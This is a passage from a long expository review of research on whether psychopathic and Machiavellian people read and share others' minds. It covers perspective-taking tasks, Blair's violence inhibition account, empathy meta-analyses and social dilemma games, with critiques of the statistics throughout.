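Both people take 80 milliseconds longer to judge the avatar's view when it differs from their own. When they judge their own view, a difference between the two views slows only Person A. Each score is the difference between two of the same person's times, so being slow at everything does not by itself produce a high score.

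Most people resemble Person A. Gardner and Thorn (2024) report in *Submentalizing* that altercentric interference in the original task is typically about 50 milliseconds. Any interference is surprising, since the avatar is irrelevant on self trials and attending to her only makes the task harder. It also persists when participants do a second task at the same time or answer under time pressure. Samson and colleagues took this as a sign that people automatically work out what someone else sees, whether or not they intend to.

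### The missing interference in psychopathic prisoners

In *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others*, Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018) gave the task to 106 men in a Connecticut prison and assessed their psychopathy with Hare's checklist. According to a report in The Atlantic, which the Genetic Literacy Project reprinted, 22 of the men were psychopathic, 28 were not, and the rest were in between.

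Like Person B, the psychopathic men showed the usual egocentric interference when they judged the avatar's view but no altercentric interference when they judged their own. Drayton and colleagues concluded that psychopathic people can take another person's perspective on purpose but are less likely than others to do it automatically. They suggested that this might help psychopathic people avoid thinking about how their actions affect their victims.

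The other trials measured egocentric interference, which is how much people's own view gets in the way when they are trying to adopt someone else's. The psychopathic men scored normally, so they found it no harder than other prisoners to set their own view aside. This result gives little information about their skill at inferring guilt or loneliness, and psychopathic people do slightly worse than average on tests of that kind.

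Drayton and colleagues also found that men with weaker altercentric interference tended to have more assault charges. This links a difference of a few hundredths of a second to behaviour outside the laboratory, but there are at least two reasons to interpret it cautiously. Hare's checklist scores criminal behaviour, so men with high psychopathy scores are likely to have more charges anyway, and the charges might be related to weaker interference only because both are related to psychopathy. Assault is also often impulsive, and a man who hits someone in a bar needn't have exploited anyone's state of mind.

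Individual interference scores are also noisy. If a man's response times typically vary by 150 milliseconds from trial to trial, and he completes 24 usable trials of each kind, the standard error of his interference score is about 43 milliseconds (150 × √(2/24)), nearly as large as the usual effect. Averaging over a group removes much of this noise, but all of it remains in a correlation across individuals. In a sample of 106, a correlation needs to be about 0.19 to reach significance, and a correlation of that size is compatible with a true value anywhere from almost zero to 0.37.

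### Whether the avatar works like an arrow

The main objection to Drayton and colleagues' interpretation is that the task could produce altercentric interference even if participants never considered what the avatar could see. People tend to look where others are facing, so on consistent trials the avatar draws their attention to the wall with all the dots. On inconsistent trials it draws their attention to a wall with only some of the dots, or none, and they lose time finding the others. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes uses the term submentalizing for ordinary processes, such as attention, that produce what looks like mindreading.

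Gardner and Thorn review much of the evidence for it. Participants' eyes move around more on inconsistent trials. Several teams replaced the avatar with an arrow and got similar interference, and one got it with a desk fan. An arrow might seem to have a point of view because people draw arrows to direct each other, so *Beyond avatars and arrows* used an unfamiliar shape, which some participants were told was an alien and others a mineral formation. The shape caused interference, but whether people believed it was alive made no detectable difference.

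Other researchers have blocked the avatar's view with a barrier or opaque goggles. This should remove the interference if participants are working out what she sees, but not if they are only following the direction of her body. The interference disappeared in some studies and stayed in others. *Level-1-visual perspective taking for human and robot avatars*, a 2025 paper, concludes that social and non-social processes probably both contribute, at different stages, and are hard to separate.

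Gardner and Thorn tried to remove the effect of attention by showing the room first and then, after the avatar had gone, a digit in the middle of the screen. In their first experiment, with 77 adults, altercentric interference in response times fell to about 15 milliseconds. Participants still made more errors on inconsistent trials, and changes designed to affect attention did not reduce them in later experiments. But the extra errors occurred only when participants had to judge the avatar's view on some trials and their own on others. Gardner and Thorn conclude that attention explains the response times in the original task, and that the errors come from the effort of choosing between two points of view that are both in use.

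This matters for Drayton and colleagues' finding, which rests on response times, the measure that attention seems to affect most. Even if the objection is right, psychopathic and other prisoners still differ, but the difference may simply be that psychopathic men's attention follows other people less. That could matter socially, since someone who doesn't notice what another person is looking at will miss a lot about what that person wants or fears. But it would not show that psychopathic men fail to represent other people's minds. There is little direct evidence for this explanation either. In a small experiment with 65 men from the general population, psychopathic traits were unrelated to how strongly either faces or arrows directed attention, although few men in such a sample are likely to be highly psychopathic.

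A next step is to compare avatars with arrows in people who differ in psychopathy. If psychopathic traits go with less interference from avatars but not from arrows, the deficit is social, whereas less interference from both would need a more general explanation. Jones and Waller designed such a study in *Spontaneous Perspective-Taking and Psychopathic Traits*, with 440 people recruited online in the United States. Each participant saw either arrows or an avatar of their own race and gender, so that nobody would treat the arrow as a person after seeing the avatar. They predicted that psychopathic traits would reduce interference from the avatar only. However, this was a student's poster, and no published paper seems to have followed, so the study can't yet count as evidence for or against Drayton and colleagues.

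### Other explanations for the missing interference

Psychopathic offenders may be good at ignoring anything irrelevant to what they are doing. In Stroop tasks, people respond to one feature of a display, such as a word, and try to ignore another that conflicts with it, such as a colour. Hamilton, Baskin-Sommers and Newman reported in 2014 that offenders with more psychopathic traits suffered less interference on a task of this kind, which did not involve other people's minds. The avatar is a similar distraction on self trials. But the participant's own view is a distraction on other trials, and it interfered with the psychopathic men as much as with anyone else, which is hard for this explanation to account for. Perhaps one's own view is too vivid for even a very focused person to ignore.

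Bigot and colleagues have a related worry. They argue that interference depends on two things: how far people confuse the two points of view, and how much priority they give to their own. Confusion increases both kinds of interference. Priority for one's own view increases egocentric interference and reduces altercentric interference. If C stands for confusion and P for priority, then

- egocentric interference = C + P;
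- altercentric interference = C - P.

Half the sum of the two scores is C, and half their difference is P. For Person A, C is 65 and P is 15. For Person B, both are 40. Person B therefore gives more priority to his own view, as one might expect of a psychopathic man, but he also keeps the two views apart better than Person A does. Drayton and colleagues' result has the same form. On this account, the missing interference would partly reflect a strength, one that is useful to somebody who wants to consider a victim's point of view without being drawn into it. The calculation is valid only if confusion and priority add together and affect both kinds of trial equally, which nobody has established.

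Bigot and colleagues tested 21 men in a Belgian forensic hospital with antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis based largely on persistent antisocial behaviour, and 19 men from the community. An avatar faced the participant across a table with a number lying between them, so a 6 to one could be a 9 to the other. When the two views conflicted, the patients' error rate rose by 19 percentage points and the other men's by 4. When the men judged the avatar's view, the increases were 21 and 2 points. These averages imply increases of about 17 and 6 points when the men judged their own view. The group difference in judging their own view does not appear to have been significant, but it is in the opposite direction to Drayton and colleagues' finding. If anything, the avatar's view seems to have interfered more with these patients' judgements than with other men's.

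The study by Bigot and colleagues is far from a direct replication of the 2018 experiment. Antisocial personality disorder overlaps with psychopathy but is much more common among offenders, and many people with the diagnosis are not psychopathic. The patients also had about half as many years of education as the comparison group, and Bigot and colleagues had to exclude 23 people whose answers were too close to guessing. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication with psychopathic prisoners.

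A lack of altercentric interference is also not unique to callous people. *The effect of avatar identity on spontaneous perspective-taking in patients with schizophrenia* (2025) compared 65 patients with 65 healthy people. When the task didn't draw attention to perspectives, the avatar's view interfered with the healthy participants' responses but not the patients'. When the task cued participants to take one perspective or the other, the patients' responses slowed too. So a person may lack the interference in one version of the task and show it in another, and lacking it doesn't necessarily make someone exploitative.

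### Watching someone's pain and being asked to feel it

Studies of emotion raise some of the same issues. *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* points out that in most studies of psychopathic people's emotions, participants just look at pictures while researchers record their reactions. A weak reaction then shows how they respond when left to themselves, which may differ from how they are able to respond.

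Meffert and colleagues (2013) tested this by changing only the instructions. They scanned 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 comparison men while the men watched short films of two hands touching in affectionate, painful, rejecting or neutral ways. The men first just watched, and later watched again with instructions to empathize with one of the people in the film. The researchers also touched and slapped the men's own hands in the scanner to find which brain regions responded when the men were touched themselves.

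When the men simply watched, the psychopathic offenders showed less activity in these regions than the comparison men did. When they tried to feel with the person, the difference became much smaller. Meffert and colleagues concluded that psychopathic people can share others' experiences in this sense, but do so less spontaneously. But activity in a region that also responds to one's own pain doesn't prove that a man feels anything like pain. The offenders might also just have paid closer attention the second time. And with groups of 18 and 26, only a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations or more would have reached significance, so the offenders' deliberate responses could still have been considerably weaker than normal.

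A larger study suggests that instructions do not always help. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned 121 imprisoned men, 37 of them high in psychopathy, as the men looked at pictures of bodily injuries. The highly psychopathic men responded fairly typically when they imagined the injury happening to themselves, but abnormally when they imagined it happening to someone else, even though the researchers had asked them to take that person's perspective. *Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing* reports a similar pattern in 100 female students. The more callous students had a weaker brain response to pictures of pain when they imagined another person in the situation, but not when they imagined themselves in it.

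The two instructions differed slightly. Someone can imagine another person's injury in a detached way, whereas Meffert and colleagues told the men to feel it with the person. Short films may also be more engaging than still pictures. But the later studies make it hard to claim that psychopathic people respond normally to others' pain whenever they are asked to.

The dot task and Meffert and colleagues' experiment suggest that psychopathic people may be less inclined than others to take in someone else's point of view or feelings unprompted. The evidence is provisional, because the first result depends on a disputed task and the second on 18 offenders. Neither experiment tested whether psychopathic people turn on their mindreading when it benefits them. Researchers told the participants to take another perspective and offered them no reward for doing it well.

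A weak propensity would also put an exploiter at a disadvantage. Once the widow's visitor had decided to defraud her, he would have a reason to study her closely and could do without the propensity. But he first had to notice that she felt guilty, when he may not have been looking for it. A man who considered other people's feelings only on purpose would miss such openings unless he made a habit of looking for them.

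## How psychopathic people respond to another person's distress

James Blair, the psychologist who led the 1996 study of story interpretation, has argued since the early 1990s that other people's distress normally inhibits violence, and that this inhibition is weak in psychopathic people. If he is right, a psychopathic person could understand a victim well, notice that they are upset, and still hurt them without discomfort.

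### How distress might restrain violence

Blair took the idea from research on animals. A dog that is losing a fight may roll over and expose its throat, and the winner will usually break off. Blair proposed that humans have a similar mechanism, which he called the violence inhibition mechanism. Suppose a small boy hits another child to get a toy truck. On Blair's account, four things normally follow:

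1. The boy perceives a sign of distress, such as crying or a sad face.
2. The sign produces an unpleasant reaction in him.
3. The reaction interrupts what he is doing, and he stops hitting.
4. After many such episodes he associates hitting with the unpleasant reaction, so that even the thought of hitting someone becomes unpleasant.

On the third step, *Deficits in emotional cognition among individuals with conduct disorder*, a review of research on antisocial children, cites evidence that a sad face can stop a child's aggression. The fourth step is ordinary learning by association, which explains why most adults don't need to see anyone cry before they decide against violence.

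A failure early in the sequence affects every later step. If the boy does not notice the crying, he has nothing to react to. If he notices it but feels little, nothing interrupts him and he gets the truck. After enough of these episodes, he has learned that hitting works but has not learned to find it unpleasant. He may grow up knowing that violence hurts people and breaks the rules, but the thought of it won't put him off. If he does feel uncomfortable but cannot stop himself, the problem lies at the third step.

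None of the steps in Blair's account requires the boy to work out what anyone believes. The child who whimpered in the bank queue reacted to the widow's distress without knowing its cause, and a child who felt nothing could still say where Maxi would look for his chocolate. The account is therefore compatible with psychopathic people having normal theory of mind. It does not predict that they will be especially good at it, and it does not explain the slight deficit that Song and colleagues found.

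The account also fits some harms better than others. A child who has been hit cries at once, but the widow may hand over her money gladly and discover the fraud a month later, too late for her distress to interrupt it. Only the aversion that people learn at the fourth step could hold a swindler back, and only if it extends from hitting to cheating.

Blair tested the fourth step by asking offenders about right and wrong. Blair defines moral transgressions, such as hitting someone, by their consequences for other people's rights and welfare. Conventional transgressions, such as talking in class, only break the rules that keep social life orderly. Children distinguish the two from about age three. If the distinction depends on having learned to find others' distress unpleasant, psychopathic people should have trouble with it, and Blair reported that psychopathic offenders did. But a prisoner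 who wants to seem reformed has a reason to condemn both kinds of transgression equally, so the offenders' answers may not reflect how they see the difference.

### Recognising distress

Psychologists have studied the first step a great deal because they can easily show people photographs of faces and ask them to name the emotion. Dawel, O'Kearney and colleagues (2012), in *Not just fear and sadness*, combined 26 studies of six emotions in faces and voices, with 1,376 participants. People with more psychopathic traits were worse at recognising fear and sadness, as Blair would expect, and the link was closest for interpersonal and affective traits. They were also worse at recognising positive emotions, which Blair would not expect, since a smile is not a distress cue. Dawel and colleagues did not find the same problem with anger or disgust, though they may have had too little data to detect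 it.

Deming and colleagues found a similar pattern among the men they scanned in Wisconsin. A general lack of attention to other people's emotions could explain trouble with happy expressions as well as distressed ones. So could a problem that at first involves only other people's distress and extends to other emotions as the child grows up, although nobody can tell from tests of adults whether this happens.

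The individual studies also disagree. Wilson, Juodis and Porter (2011), in *Fear and Loathing in Psychopaths*, note that several found no recognition deficit, which makes it harder to treat poor recognition as a sign that the amygdala is not working properly. In other studies, people high in psychopathy named emotions accurately but took longer to do so.

Poor recognition of distress would both help and hinder someone who exploits others. He would miss the signal that makes other people stop, but he would also miss signs that a victim was frightened, lonely or about to call the police. He would do much better if he recognised distress well but reacted to it weakly.

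### Reacting to distress

Emotional arousal makes people sweat slightly, and sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better. Researchers can measure this change with two electrodes on the fingers, without relying on what people say about themselves. Blair and colleagues (1997), in *The Psychopathic Individual*, showed pictures of distress, threatening pictures and neutral pictures to 18 psychopathic men and 18 other prisoners. The psychopathic men had weaker skin responses than the other prisoners to the pictures of distress, but not to the threatening or neutral ones. Both groups were in prison, so criminality or prison life alone can't easily explain the difference.

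The study supports a weak reaction to distress in psychopathic men, but it is weaker evidence that their reaction to threats is normal. With 18 people in each group, a difference had to be about 0.7 standard deviations to reach significance, and significant differences in such small studies tend to be overestimates. The study would also have missed a true reduction of half a standard deviation in the response to threat about 70% of the time, so psychopathic men may also react somewhat less to threats.

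Startle experiments give similar results. People usually blink harder at a sudden noise while looking at something unpleasant, because they are already on the defensive. Non-psychopathic participants blinked harder during scenes of people being victimised than during neutral scenes, but psychopathic participants blinked more weakly. A weaker blink usually means that the viewer finds a picture pleasant or absorbing.

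*Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (Campos, Pasion and colleagues, 2022) describes two reviews of this research. In a 2016 meta-analysis by Hoppenbrouwers and colleagues, psychopathic people had weaker automatic reactions to others' distress in heart rate, skin conductance and startle, but showed no significant deficit when they had to evaluate the emotion consciously. In a 2020 review by Northam and Dadds, children with high callous-unemotional traits also had weaker bodily reactions, especially to things happening to other people, but studies of their reported feelings and behavior gave much less consistent results.

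This is perhaps the best support for the idea that a person can recognise distress and be unmoved by it. Inattention could still explain the lack of response. Burghart and Mier (2022), in *No feelings for me, no feelings for you*, mention the possibility that psychopathic people concentrate so narrowly on their goals that they filter out everything else, including a victim's feelings. They cite an experiment in which 22 men and women on parole looked at pictures of people in pain. When the researchers told them to increase their concern, activity rose in brain areas associated with affective empathy, even among those with high psychopathy scores. If attention is the problem, distress should affect psychopathic people more when it matters to their plans. A swindler would then react most strongly to the widow's tears when he needed to know what she was feeling, rather than when his reaction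 would do most to protect her from cruelty.

### Imagining one's own pain and someone else's

Decety and colleagues asked prisoners to imagine injuries, such as a finger caught in a door, happening to themselves or to someone else. When they imagined themselves injured, the highly psychopathic men responded more strongly than the 40 men with low scores in several brain regions that are active when people experience pain, including the anterior insula. When they imagined someone else injured, they responded less strongly than the low scorers. These results are evidence against the explanation that psychopathic people are indifferent to others' pain simply because they react weakly to all pain, including their own.

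When the injury was someone else's, men with higher scores on Factor 1, the interpersonal and affective part of Hare's checklist, tended to show less activity in the insula (r = -0.27) and amygdala (r = -0.26). These correlations are modest, each accounting for about 7% of the variation between men, but they suggest that a highly psychopathic man can vividly imagine how a crushed finger would feel to him without being troubled by someone else's. He might even use what he imagines for himself to work out what the other person feels.

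Men with higher Factor 1 scores also had more activity in the ventral striatum when they imagined someone else in pain (r = 0.21). This region responds when people expect a reward, and Decety and colleagues suggest that these men may have found other people's pain pleasant or exciting. If so, they might hurt people even when they had nothing else to gain, which indifference alone would not explain. The evidence for enjoyment is weak, because the ventral striatum is also involved in other kinds of motivation and a brain scan cannot show what the men felt.

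Other brain-scanning studies did not find weaker responses in people with psychopathic traits. *Brain Basis of Psychopathy in Criminal Offenders and General Population* reports that violent psychopathic offenders responded more strongly than comparison participants to film scenes of violence, in the insula among other regions. Such scenes show attackers as well as victims, so the offenders may have been reacting to the fight. That explanation fits less well with *Psychopathic traits modulate functional connectivity during pain perception and perspective-taking*, a study of women in prison that used painful and non-painful pictures. Women with higher psychopathy scores showed no overall difference in brain activation. Their scores related only to how activity in different regions rose and fell together. Bodily reactions support Blair's account better than brain scans do.

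### Whether an unpleasant reaction makes them stop

Someone could react normally to another person's distress and still carry on. *Psychopathic tendency in violent offenders is associated with reduced aversive Pavlovian inhibition* describes an experiment on this third step, whether a reaction makes someone hold back. The participants first learned to associate certain cues with something unpleasant. Such cues tend to make people hold back from what they are doing, even when the cues are irrelevant to it. The more psychopathic offenders held back less. Yet their amygdala had responded more strongly to the unpleasant cues during the learning, so a weak reaction does not seem to explain why they held back less.

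These cues were not signs of another person's distress, and violent offenders as a group behaved no differently from healthy volunteers. But the result raises the possibility that some psychopathic people feel the discomfort Blair describes, but it does not stop them. If so, a treatment that strengthened their emotional reactions would do little good.

### Boys who know and boys who care

*The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, a review, describes a proposal that the two conditions are opposites: autistic people have difficulty understanding others but not sharing their feelings, while psychopathic people have the reverse problem. Alice Jones and her colleagues tested the idea in *Feeling, caring, knowing* (2010). They compared 96 boys aged 9 to 16 in four groups:

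- 21 boys with psychopathic tendencies, meaning both conduct problems and high callous-unemotional traits;
- 23 boys with conduct problems alone;
- 21 autistic boys;
- 31 comparison boys.

The researchers measured caring by asking the boys to imagine being aggressive towards another boy, either in response to provocation or to get something they wanted, and to rate how much they would care about various outcomes. When they imagined using aggression to get something, boys with psychopathic tendencies said they would care less than comparison boys about making the victim feel bad, and more about being the boss. They also said they would feel less bad about what they had done than the autistic boys did. The autistic boys and the boys with conduct problems alone reported concern for victims similar to that of the comparison boys.

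The boys with psychopathic tendencies also expected to feel less fear in frightening situations. On a scale from 1 to 4, they averaged 2.28, compared with 2.90 for comparison boys and 3.09 for autistic boys. Their guilt ratings were lower too (2.89, compared with 3.35 for comparison boys), but this difference could have been due to chance. Jones and colleagues suspect that some boys gave the answer they thought adults wanted, because the question asked about guilt directly.

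The evidence that these boys understood other people normally is weaker than the evidence that they cared less. Nearly everyone got full marks on the false-belief questions, so those results provide little evidence. In a harder task, the boys watched cartoons of two triangles that seemed to trick or coax each other, and described what was happening. They could score up to 20 points, with higher scores for describing the triangles' movements as deliberate attempts to affect each other's thoughts or feelings.

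| Group | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison boys | 13.75 | 2.19 |
| Conduct problems alone | 13.16 | 2.57 |
| Psychopathic tendencies | 12.26 | 2.68 |
| Autistic boys | 11.19 | 2.90 |

The autistic boys scored significantly lower than the comparison boys. The boys with psychopathic tendencies did not score significantly lower, but their average was about 0.6 standard deviations below the comparison group's, more than twice the gap implied by Song and colleagues' pooled result. The groups were small and the analysis corrected for comparing four of them, so a true gap of that size would have reached significance only about a third of the time. Some of the gap may reflect intelligence, because the boys with psychopathic tendencies had an average IQ of 87 and the comparison boys 100.

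The study provides reasonable evidence that callous boys care less about victims than other boys do, but only weak evidence that they understand people just as well. It also can't fully separate the effects of callousness from those of conduct problems. The boys with psychopathic tendencies had more severe conduct problems than the boys with conduct problems alone, and the researchers left out the six boys who were callous but well behaved.

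### What the pooled results add

Campos and colleagues' own meta-analysis is much larger, with 477 records and 142,692 participants. They count empathic concern and personal distress as parts of affective empathy. The table shows how many standard deviations each group scored below its comparison group.

| Group | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy |
|---|---|---|
| People high in psychopathy | -0.22 | -0.40 |
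| Antisocial groups | -0.43 | -0.11 |

People high in psychopathy had more trouble with affective empathy, while people in antisocial groups had more trouble with understanding others (cognitive empathy). For example, an impulsive young man who gets into fights may be able to feel sorry for someone once he realises the person is upset, whereas a psychopathic man is more likely to realise it and not feel sorry. These are averages, though, and the psychopathic groups were below normal on both measures. Their shortfall in cognitive empathy is close to the quarter of a standard deviation that follows from Song and colleagues' correlation, although Campos and colleagues included a broader range of measures.

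Of the psychopathic traits, callous and unemotional traits had the strongest relationship with empathy, with correlations of -0.34 to -0.46 for affective empathy and about -0.26 for cognitive empathy. Boldness was practically unrelated to cognitive empathy (0.03), although some researchers had suggested that bold, fearless people make up for their lack of feeling with superior understanding. The less benign interpersonal traits, which include lying and manipulation, went with lower affective empathy (-0.25) and slightly lower cognitive empathy (-0.16), which gives no support to the idea that manipulators are gifted mindreaders.

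Goodhew and Edwards tried to separate the components of empathy more finely in a study of 300 adults, with an average age of about 20, which Petrova (2026) reports in *Researchers map specific empathy blind spots found in psychopathic personalities*. Participants rated themselves for three psychopathic traits and three kinds of empathy:

- callousness went with lower affective empathy and lower empathic concern;
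- egocentricity, or putting one's own needs first, went with lower empathic concern only;
- antisociality, which covers impulsive, aggressive and rule-breaking behaviour, went with lower cognitive empathy only.

The egocentric participants come closest to understanding and sharing others' feelings while still putting themselves first. But the analysis measured what each kind of empathy contributed after accounting for the other two. An egocentric person could have below-average affective empathy overall, and it would not show up as a separate effect if it always came with low concern. Participants also rated their own understanding of others, and such ratings are a poor guide to actual ability.

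### How much of the link is true by definition

In Goodhew and Edwards's study, the three kinds of empathy together explained 58% of the variation in callousness but only 8% of the variation in antisociality. The first figure is equivalent to a very high correlation, about 0.76, but callousness and empathy are similar traits, since the scales for both include questions about how much people care about others' feelings.

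Hare's checklist has the same problem to a lesser degree, because only one of its twenty items directly concerns callousness and lack of empathy. Suppose that this item measured empathy perfectly and the other nineteen were unrelated to it. If scores on the item had a standard deviation of 0.7 and total scores had one of 7, the overlap would produce a correlation with a magnitude of 0.7/7, or 0.1. The overlap alone could therefore create only a small association. On a scale made up mostly of questions about coldness, it could account for nearly all of the association.

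Burghart and Mier combined 72 articles, covering 15,016 participants, on how psychopathy relates to empathy, to difficulty identifying one's own emotions, or to both. They measured empathy with the self-report Interpersonal Reactivity Index, which 65 of the 87 samples had completed. Psychopathy correlated at -0.29 with empathic concern, -0.22 with perspective-taking and -0.14 with personal distress. They acknowledge that the psychopathy and empathy measures share some content. The results for empathic concern differed greatly when they analysed the psychopathy scales separately.

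| Psychopathy measure | Who provides the ratings | Correlation with empathic concern | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triarchic measure, meanness | Participant | -0.62 | -0.70 to -0.54 |
| Psychopathic Personality Inventory, coldheartedness | Participant | -0.51 | -0.67 to -0.36 |
| Levenson scale, primary psychopathy | Participant | -0.49 | -0.55 to -0.43 |
| Hare's checklist, Factor 1 | Trained assessor | -0.02 | -0.29 to 0.26 |
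| Hare's checklist, Factor 2 | Trained assessor | 0.02 | -0.25 to 0.29 |

Psychopathy is strongly associated with low empathy when people rate themselves on both, but the association is close to zero when an assessor rates their psychopathy. This is a problem for the view that low concern is the core of psychopathy, because the checklist assessors use is the standard measure and its Factor 1 includes callousness. Assessors who had read these people's files judged some of them to be callous, yet the people themselves reported about as much concern as anyone else.

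Prisoners who described themselves as caring may have been lying or may have overestimated their own kindness. They have good reasons to appear caring, which is easy to do on a questionnaire. Assessors may also judge callousness largely from the crimes in a person's file, which are not always a good guide to what the person feels. The checklist results come from only six samples, and their intervals are wide enough to include a correlation of nearly -0.3. These results show that the case for low concern depends heavily on studies in which people rate both their own psychopathy and their own concern, but they do not show that psychopathic offenders feel normal concern.

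Personal distress is the part of the questionnaire closest to the unpleasant reaction in Blair's account, so callous people should report especially little of it. But in Burghart and Mier's results, it correlated at only -0.12 with meanness and at -0.54 with boldness. Several of the distress items are about losing one's composure in an emergency, and bold people by definition stay calm. Surgeons and firefighters might score low for the same reason without being indifferent to the people they help.

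Skin conductance and startle measures largely avoid the circularity, because no psychopathy scale has items about sweating or blinking. They are also closer to what Blair describes. But they measure only whether a person reacts, and Blair's account is about whether the reaction changes what the person does. To test that, researchers would have to give psychopathic people a chance to gain at someone else's expense, vary how much distress the other person showed, and see whether the participants took less when the distress was greater.

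## How Machiavellian people predict and exploit others

Most studies that gave Machiavellians mindreading tests found no advantage, and several found a disadvantage. Machiavellians had seemed more likely than psychopathic people to be skilled mindreaders because they are supposed to plan ahead. Tamás Bereczkei, a psychologist at the University of Pécs who wrote a book on Machiavellianism, credits them with "a penetrating, rational, and sober mind undisturbed by emotions".

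### Scores on mindreading tests

Paal and Bereczkei (2007), in *Adult theory of mind, cooperation, Machiavellianism*, found no significant correlation between Machiavellianism and mindreading. Paál's (2011) doctoral thesis, *Machiavelliánus döntéshozó stratégiák a szociális kapcsolatokban*, reports on 216 students at Pécs who filled in the Mach-IV and listened to 14 stories, most of which involved someone being misled, on purpose or by accident. After each story they chose between pairs of statements, as in the Imposing Memory Task. Paál had predicted that Machiavellian students would do better, but they made slightly more mistakes (r = 0.113), though this could have been due to chance.

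The correlation of 0.113 with mistakes is usually counted as a null result, but with 216 people it is compatible with a true value between about -0.02 and 0.24. The students may have had a deficit as large as the one Song and colleagues found for psychopathy, or somewhat larger, but any advantage would have to be very small.

Machiavellian students may also have made more mistakes only because they were less cooperative. Among 123 of the students, those who described themselves as more cooperative made fewer mistakes (r = -0.27) and were much less Machiavellian (r = -0.59). If Machiavellianism were related to mistakes only through cooperativeness, the two would be expected to correlate at 0.16, the product of these correlations, which is close to what Paál observed. Machiavellians may therefore read minds about as well as equally uncooperative people who are less Machiavellian.

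Later studies gave less support to the idea that Machiavellian people are skilled mindreaders. Lyons, Caldwell and Shultz (2010) found in *Mind-reading and manipulation* that Machiavellian people did worse on the Imposing Memory Task. In *Investigating Theory of Mind deficits in nonclinical psychopathy and Machiavellianism*, Ali and Chamorro-Premuzic (2010) tested how well people recognised emotions in faces, eyes and voices, and Machiavellian participants scored lower overall. Edit Szabó's doctoral dissertation, *Behind the mask of manipulation* (2020), concludes that studies using general tests of mindreading have not found a positive link between test scores and manipulation.

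Al Aïn, Carré and colleagues (2013), in *What is the emotional core of the multidimensional Machiavellian personality trait?*, tested 107 French adults aged 18 to 30 and found that those with higher Mach-IV scores did worse on the Eyes test (r = -0.25). The correlation was -0.30 for the items about a cynical view of people but only -0.12 for the items about using deceit. This difference doesn't establish that cynics misread people while deceivers read them normally, because a gap of this size could easily arise by chance in a sample of 107, and the cynicism items had very low internal consistency (0.41).

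Trouble identifying one's own emotions (alexithymia) could explain part of the result. It correlated with Machiavellianism (r = 0.42) and with lower scores on the Eyes test (r = -0.26). Controlling for alexithymia would weaken the correlation between Machiavellianism and Eyes test scores from -0.25 to about -0.16, which would not be significant in a sample this small.

Brain scans provide some evidence against the idea that Machiavellian people are cold but perceptive manipulators. In *Theory of mind and empathic explanations of Machiavellianism*, Bagozzi, Verbeke and colleagues (2013) found that more Machiavellian people had less activity in regions associated with mindreading, such as the temporoparietal junction, but more in regions associated with sharing emotions, including the insula. The researchers conclude that Machiavellians are worse at mindreading but respond more readily to others'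 emotions, which is almost the opposite of Bereczkei's description. However, less activity might also mean that someone is making less effort or needs less effort, so the scans are weaker evidence about skill than the test scores are.

### Interest in other people's minds

Machiavellians might still think about other people's minds more often than most, even if they are no better at it. Esperger and Bereczkei (2012), in *Machiavellianism and Spontaneous Mentalization*, tried to measure this by asking people to describe their impressions of a set of pictures, without telling them to consider what anyone in the pictures was thinking. Participants who were more Machiavellian did so more often.

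Esperger and Bereczkei treat this as a difference in motivation. In their view, people who keep guessing what others think and intend are better able to mislead them. This motivation would distinguish Machiavellians from the psychopathic prisoners in the dot task, who seemed less affected than other prisoners by what the avatar could see. But the two tasks have little in common, since people respond in the dot task within a fraction of a second, whereas someone describing a picture has time to decide what to mention.

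The picture task also has no right answers. A participant who writes that a smiling man is planning to cheat his companion has described a mental state, whether or not anything in the picture suggests it. Suspicious people may produce many such descriptions. The result is good evidence that Machiavellians are interested in other people's motives, or at least inclined to talk about them, but not that they judge those motives correctly. A person could easily have this interest and still do slightly worse on the tests.

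### Planners and antagonists

The label "Machiavellian" may also cover people with different abilities. *Re-conceptualizing Machiavellianism and Social-Cognitive Skills* describes a study of 461 college students that measured several dimensions of the trait separately. The study also measured how well students perceived what individuals are like and how well they predicted social behaviour more generally. More planful students did better at both skills, while more antagonistic students did worse. Cynicism and the drive to get ahead were generally unrelated to either skill.

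A total score can hide such a pattern. Suppose that planfulness correlates at 0.2 with mindreading and antagonism at -0.2, and that the two traits correlate at 0.3 with each other. These numbers are invented. If a questionnaire gives planfulness a weight of *p* and antagonism a weight of *a*, the total score correlates with mindreading at

(0.2*p* - 0.2*a*) / √(*p*² + *a*² + 0.6*pa*).

With equal weights the result is zero. If antagonism counts three times as much, it is about -0.12. A research team using the first weighting would report no relationship and a team using the second would report a slight deficit, although both had given the same people the same mindreading test. Neither team would detect the planners' advantage.

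Older questionnaires seem to give antagonism a lot of weight. *Re-conceptualizing Machiavellianism and Social-Cognitive Skills* criticises them for mixing antagonism with poor self-control, even though Machiavellian people are supposed to be calculating. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a meta-analysis of 143 studies, finds no convincing evidence that people who score high on existing tests plan their behaviour carefully. It also finds no meaningful relationship between Machiavellianism and intelligence, although only 15 of its results concern Machiavellianism.

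The study of 461 students is also relevant to Paál's explanation for her result. Following the psychologist Doris McIlwain, she distinguishes two ways of predicting people. The first is to work out what is distinctive about a particular person. The second, which Paál calls nomothetic, is to consider what people of a given type usually do in a given kind of situation. She suggests that Machiavellians mostly rely on this general knowledge, and that her short stories gave them too little information to tell what type of person a character was.

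If she is right, Machiavellians should be good at predicting people in general but not at judging individuals. In the study of 461 students, however, planful participants were better at both and antagonistic participants were worse at both, so the type of Machiavellian seems to matter more than the type of skill. But one study of students can't settle this. Planful people may also take tests more carefully, and honest people who plan well might have the same advantage.

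### Watching what partners do

Bereczkei, Deak and colleagues (2013) write in *Neural correlates of Machiavellian strategies in a social dilemma task* that Machiavellians have deficits in mindreading, yet typically do very well in social dilemmas, where self-interest conflicts with the interest of the group. They may do well by watching what their partners do and adjusting. A player who sees that someone has contributed generously three times in a row can expect it to happen again without knowing why. Czibor and Bereczkei argued for this explanation in a 2012 paper whose title attributes Machiavellians' success to monitoring their partners.

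Their research used the public goods game, which Czibor (2014) describes in her doctoral thesis, *Döntések társas dilemmahelyzetekben*. She had 150 students play it in groups of five strangers for five rounds. In each round, every player received a sum of money and decided how much to put into a common pool. The experimenter doubled the pool and divided it equally among the five, whatever each had contributed. Players were identified only by a code, but they could see one another's contributions and earnings.

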